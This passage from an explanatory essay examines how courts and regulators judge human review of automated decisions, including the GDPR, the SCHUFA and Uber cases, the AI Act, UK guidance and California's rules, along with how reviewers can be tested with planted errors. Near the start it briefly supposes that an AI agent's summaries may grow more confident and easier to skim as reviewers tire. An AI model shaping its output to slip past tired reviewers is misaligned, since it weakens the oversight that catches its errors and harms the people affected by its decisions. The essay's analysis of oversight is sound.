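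- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes are high.

If an accountant spends 20 seconds each on a one-line invoice and a forty-page contract, they have probably not read the contract. Most warning signs like this can also have innocent explanations, such as practice or a better AI agent, so they are a reason to plant more errors in the work and check whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss the planted errors, the organisation can give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them.

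These measures stop working if they become targets. For example, an accountant whose bonus depends on review time can leave the contract open on the screen without reading it.

The agent's behaviour is also worth watching, because its summaries may become more confident and easier to skim as reviewers tire, especially if its developer trains it on their approvals. The organisation should repeat the test after any major update to the model, even if nothing looks wrong, because the new version may make errors that its reviewers have never seen.

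## What courts and regulators accept as human involvement

An organisation that plants errors among real cases can find out how many its reviewers catch. Courts and regulators rarely have such figures when they decide whether a person was involved enough for a decision to count as a human one. The answer can determine whether a rejected job applicant or a dismissed driver has a right to an explanation or a hearing.

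Most of the rules concern decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job or benefits. They rarely apply to a coding agent's commands or a robotaxi's choice of lane.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

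A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "confirm" on every decision. The European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they last revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring that the involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK regulator, the ICO, said in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the automated recommendation.

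In Sterz and colleagues' terms, authority is part of causal power and competence contributes to epistemic access. "Routinely" is harder to apply, because even a perfect reviewer will agree with a reliable system almost every time.

A company can also place the human after the step that in effect determines the outcome. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), an applicant with a negative score asked SCHUFA for more information in 2018, and the company treated the logic of its system as a trade secret. On a narrow reading of Article 22, only the bank had made a decision.

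The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The score therefore fell under Article 22 even though bank staff were involved in the lending decision. The judgment sets no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on the score.

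### Uber's risk team

The court case that most fully tested a human reviewer's role involved four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. It said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, and that internal protocols required them to examine other facts before confirming fraud.

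In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this account because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber claimed that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the company failed to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

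Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The fourth driver lost on this point because neither side disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court.

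The risk team had formal power to clear a driver and instructions to look at the evidence. The court wanted evidence that the team had used that power. Case notes would have helped, and so would a count of the flagged drivers the team had cleared. That count would show that the team changed some outcomes, but not that it improved them, since it might have cleared the wrong people. Similarly, the interview shows that the driver had a chance to speak, but not that anything the driver said could have changed the result.

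The court also held that the GDPR's right to information about a system's logic covers only fully automated decisions, so the three drivers won access to that information and the fourth did not. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and that the person affected then has just as much reason to want an explanation. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a real reviewer may owe people less information about its software.

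The court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator. Biber lists calculating fraud probability scores among the processes the court treated as automated decisions. As in the SCHUFA case, a score could count as a decision even though other steps might follow.

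In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber over suspensions between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

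Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Even if the fine stands, it will do little to clarify how much review is enough, because the authority found no human reviewer. A pending Dutch collective claim, published by Rechtspraak, may raise a harder question because it challenges how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, and no company could have a person consider each of those decisions.

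### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts from the design of the system. Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to build them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output correctly
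- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 obliges the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties cover causal power and epistemic access well, but they cover self-control much less. Article 14 does name automation bias, and it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation were aware of this tendency and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

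Over-reliance can have serious consequences in the settings the Act covers. Biber cites a Spanish system that estimates the risk of repeated domestic violence. Of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, the system had rated 14 at low or non-specific risk. Those figures alone don't show whether police officers trusted the ratings too much or had no better information.

The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation is important because Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many errors as one person alone.

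Baum and Laux point out that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the EU AI Act require different human roles. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring someone in the loop, while Article 14 requires someone on the loop. If software rejects loan applications while an employee watches a dashboard and can switch the software off, the employee's role may satisfy Article 14, but each rejection is still solely automated under Article 22.

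An amendment has postponed companies' high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban with a more permissive system based on safeguards. Within some limits, an employer may now let software reject applicants, but must tell them about the decision, let them contest it, and let them ask for a human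 to intervene.

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the test for human involvement. The person should review every decision while they can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The organisation should keep a record of how they were involved.

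Several of the arrangements described earlier would fail this test. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. Those decisions are solely automated, as are the cases that an exception-handling system settles without referring them to a person. People who design or build a system don't count either, because their work ends long before the decision about a particular person. A team that sets an AI system's limits and keeps revising them may be overseeing it in Baum and Laux's sense, but would not meet the UK test for individual decisions.

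An approval gate can count as human involvement, depending on how people use it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that hiring managers using automated recruitment tools often studied the high scorers and were unlikely to review the other candidates. Most of the employers the regulator examined still thought the tools only supported human decisions, since managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves.

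In the ICO's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person carries them out. A green candidate for the same job may get a proper human decision. The candidates the tool rates lowest are therefore the least likely to have its work checked, though they need that check most.

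Lack of time probably explains much of this. If 450 candidates were red (an invented number), glancing at each for five seconds would take under 40 minutes, while reading each application for five minutes would take nearly a full working week. The manager has authority, training and access to every answer, but realistically has no time to use them.

The guidance may still change. The ICO published it for consultation and plans to use it in a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

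### California's definition

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A business avoids these rules if a human is involved, and the definition of involvement has three parts. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output. They must review and analyse that output and any other information relevant to the decision. They must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

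The second part depends on what the reviewer does. A manager who could have read an application but didn't has not analysed anything, so the red candidates' rejections would probably fail this part too. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, is mostly about what overseers are able to do.

| | GDPR Article 22, as guidelines and the Uber ruling apply it | EU AI Act | UK draft guidance | California |
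|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | To change the decision | To override the output or stop the system | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision |
| **Information** | All relevant data | The system's limits, output and anomalies | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information |
| **Competence** | Enough to change the decision | Necessary competence and training | Suitable training and qualifications | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
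| **Time** | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum, but before the decision applies | No minimum |
| **Evidence** | Signs that staff influenced the result | Logs of the system's operation | A record of how the person was involved | None in the definition |

The first three rows correspond to causal power and epistemic access. Self-control and fitting intentions have no row because the tests barely cover them. A reviewer with a quota of 100 cases an hour, or a bonus for agreeing with the software, could still have all the authority and training the tests require.

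### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software, since governments can answer critics by promising a human check without fixing the software.

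Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and reject that justification. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to show that its human review worked before it adopted the algorithm, rather than defend its reviewers only after it had deactivated the drivers.

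The argument is strongest where an agency could decide not to use the software, and weaker where the alternative is an overworked official who makes more mistakes than the software. Sterz and colleagues also point to cases in which human operators caught a system's errors, so concluding that oversight fails in general would go too far. But Green's demand for evidence beforehand doesn't depend on that conclusion.

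A second criticism concerns the overseer, who can become the "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier and take the blame without having had control. Madeleine Elish, who coined the term, wrote that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral one protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The passage appears in TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor. (The Tempe safety driver, whom prosecutors charged while leaving Uber alone, is only a partial example because her controls worked.)

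A law that requires a named overseer can create this position. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects hundreds of people, the employer can blame the manager who clicked "reject". Data protection law limits this tactic somewhat, because its duties fall mainly on the organisation. Uber, for example, had to answer for the Kraków team's work. But the tests don't prevent an employer from disciplining a reviewer it gave five seconds per case.

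### The right to a human hearing

Some lawyers and judges would answer Green that human review has value for reasons other than accuracy. In 2019 an Italian administrative court considered software that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to schools. The software had sent thousands to the wrong posts. As Biber describes the ruling, the court held that even perfect software could never fully replace an inquiry by a human official, and that automation should have only a supporting role.

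On this view, a teacher the state sends to the other end of the country deserves to have somebody consider their circumstances, whether or not the posting changes. A person may also forgive mistakes that software won't, such as Biber's example of a misspelt name or a wrong date on a benefit application. German law reflects a similar idea by reserving discretionary administrative decisions for humans.

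This is a good reason to give people a hearing, but it doesn't justify token review, because an official who never opens the file hasn't heard anyone. Officials need time and information to respect the person, just as they do to catch errors. The hearing can also take place after the original decision. A benefits office could let software approve straightforward claims and offer every rejected claimant a conversation with an official who can reverse the result. The office would still have to measure separately how many wrong rejections those conversations correct.

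### What the rules leave unmeasured

The legal tests mostly concern whether a person had a real chance to influence the result. None of the provisions described here requires an organisation to measure what share of wrong decisions its reviewers catch. An organisation can meet the UK draft's list of criteria, for example, without testing whether its reviewers notice wrong decisions. The TechDispatch paper sets a higher standard by calling oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, but it expressly offers no legal interpretation.

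This is partly because a court has to rule on one driver or one applicant, while a catch rate describes a whole team. A small employer may also have too few cases to measure its catch rate precisely, and people disagree about the right answer for some decisions.

Still, a rough test would take little effort. The employer with the colour-coded tool could slip 20 strong invented applications with red labels into the pile and count how many the manager moves forward. If the manager moved only one forward, the true catch rate would probably be below 25%. The employer would then know that the manager was rejecting most good candidates with a wrong score, whatever the company's records showed about human involvement.
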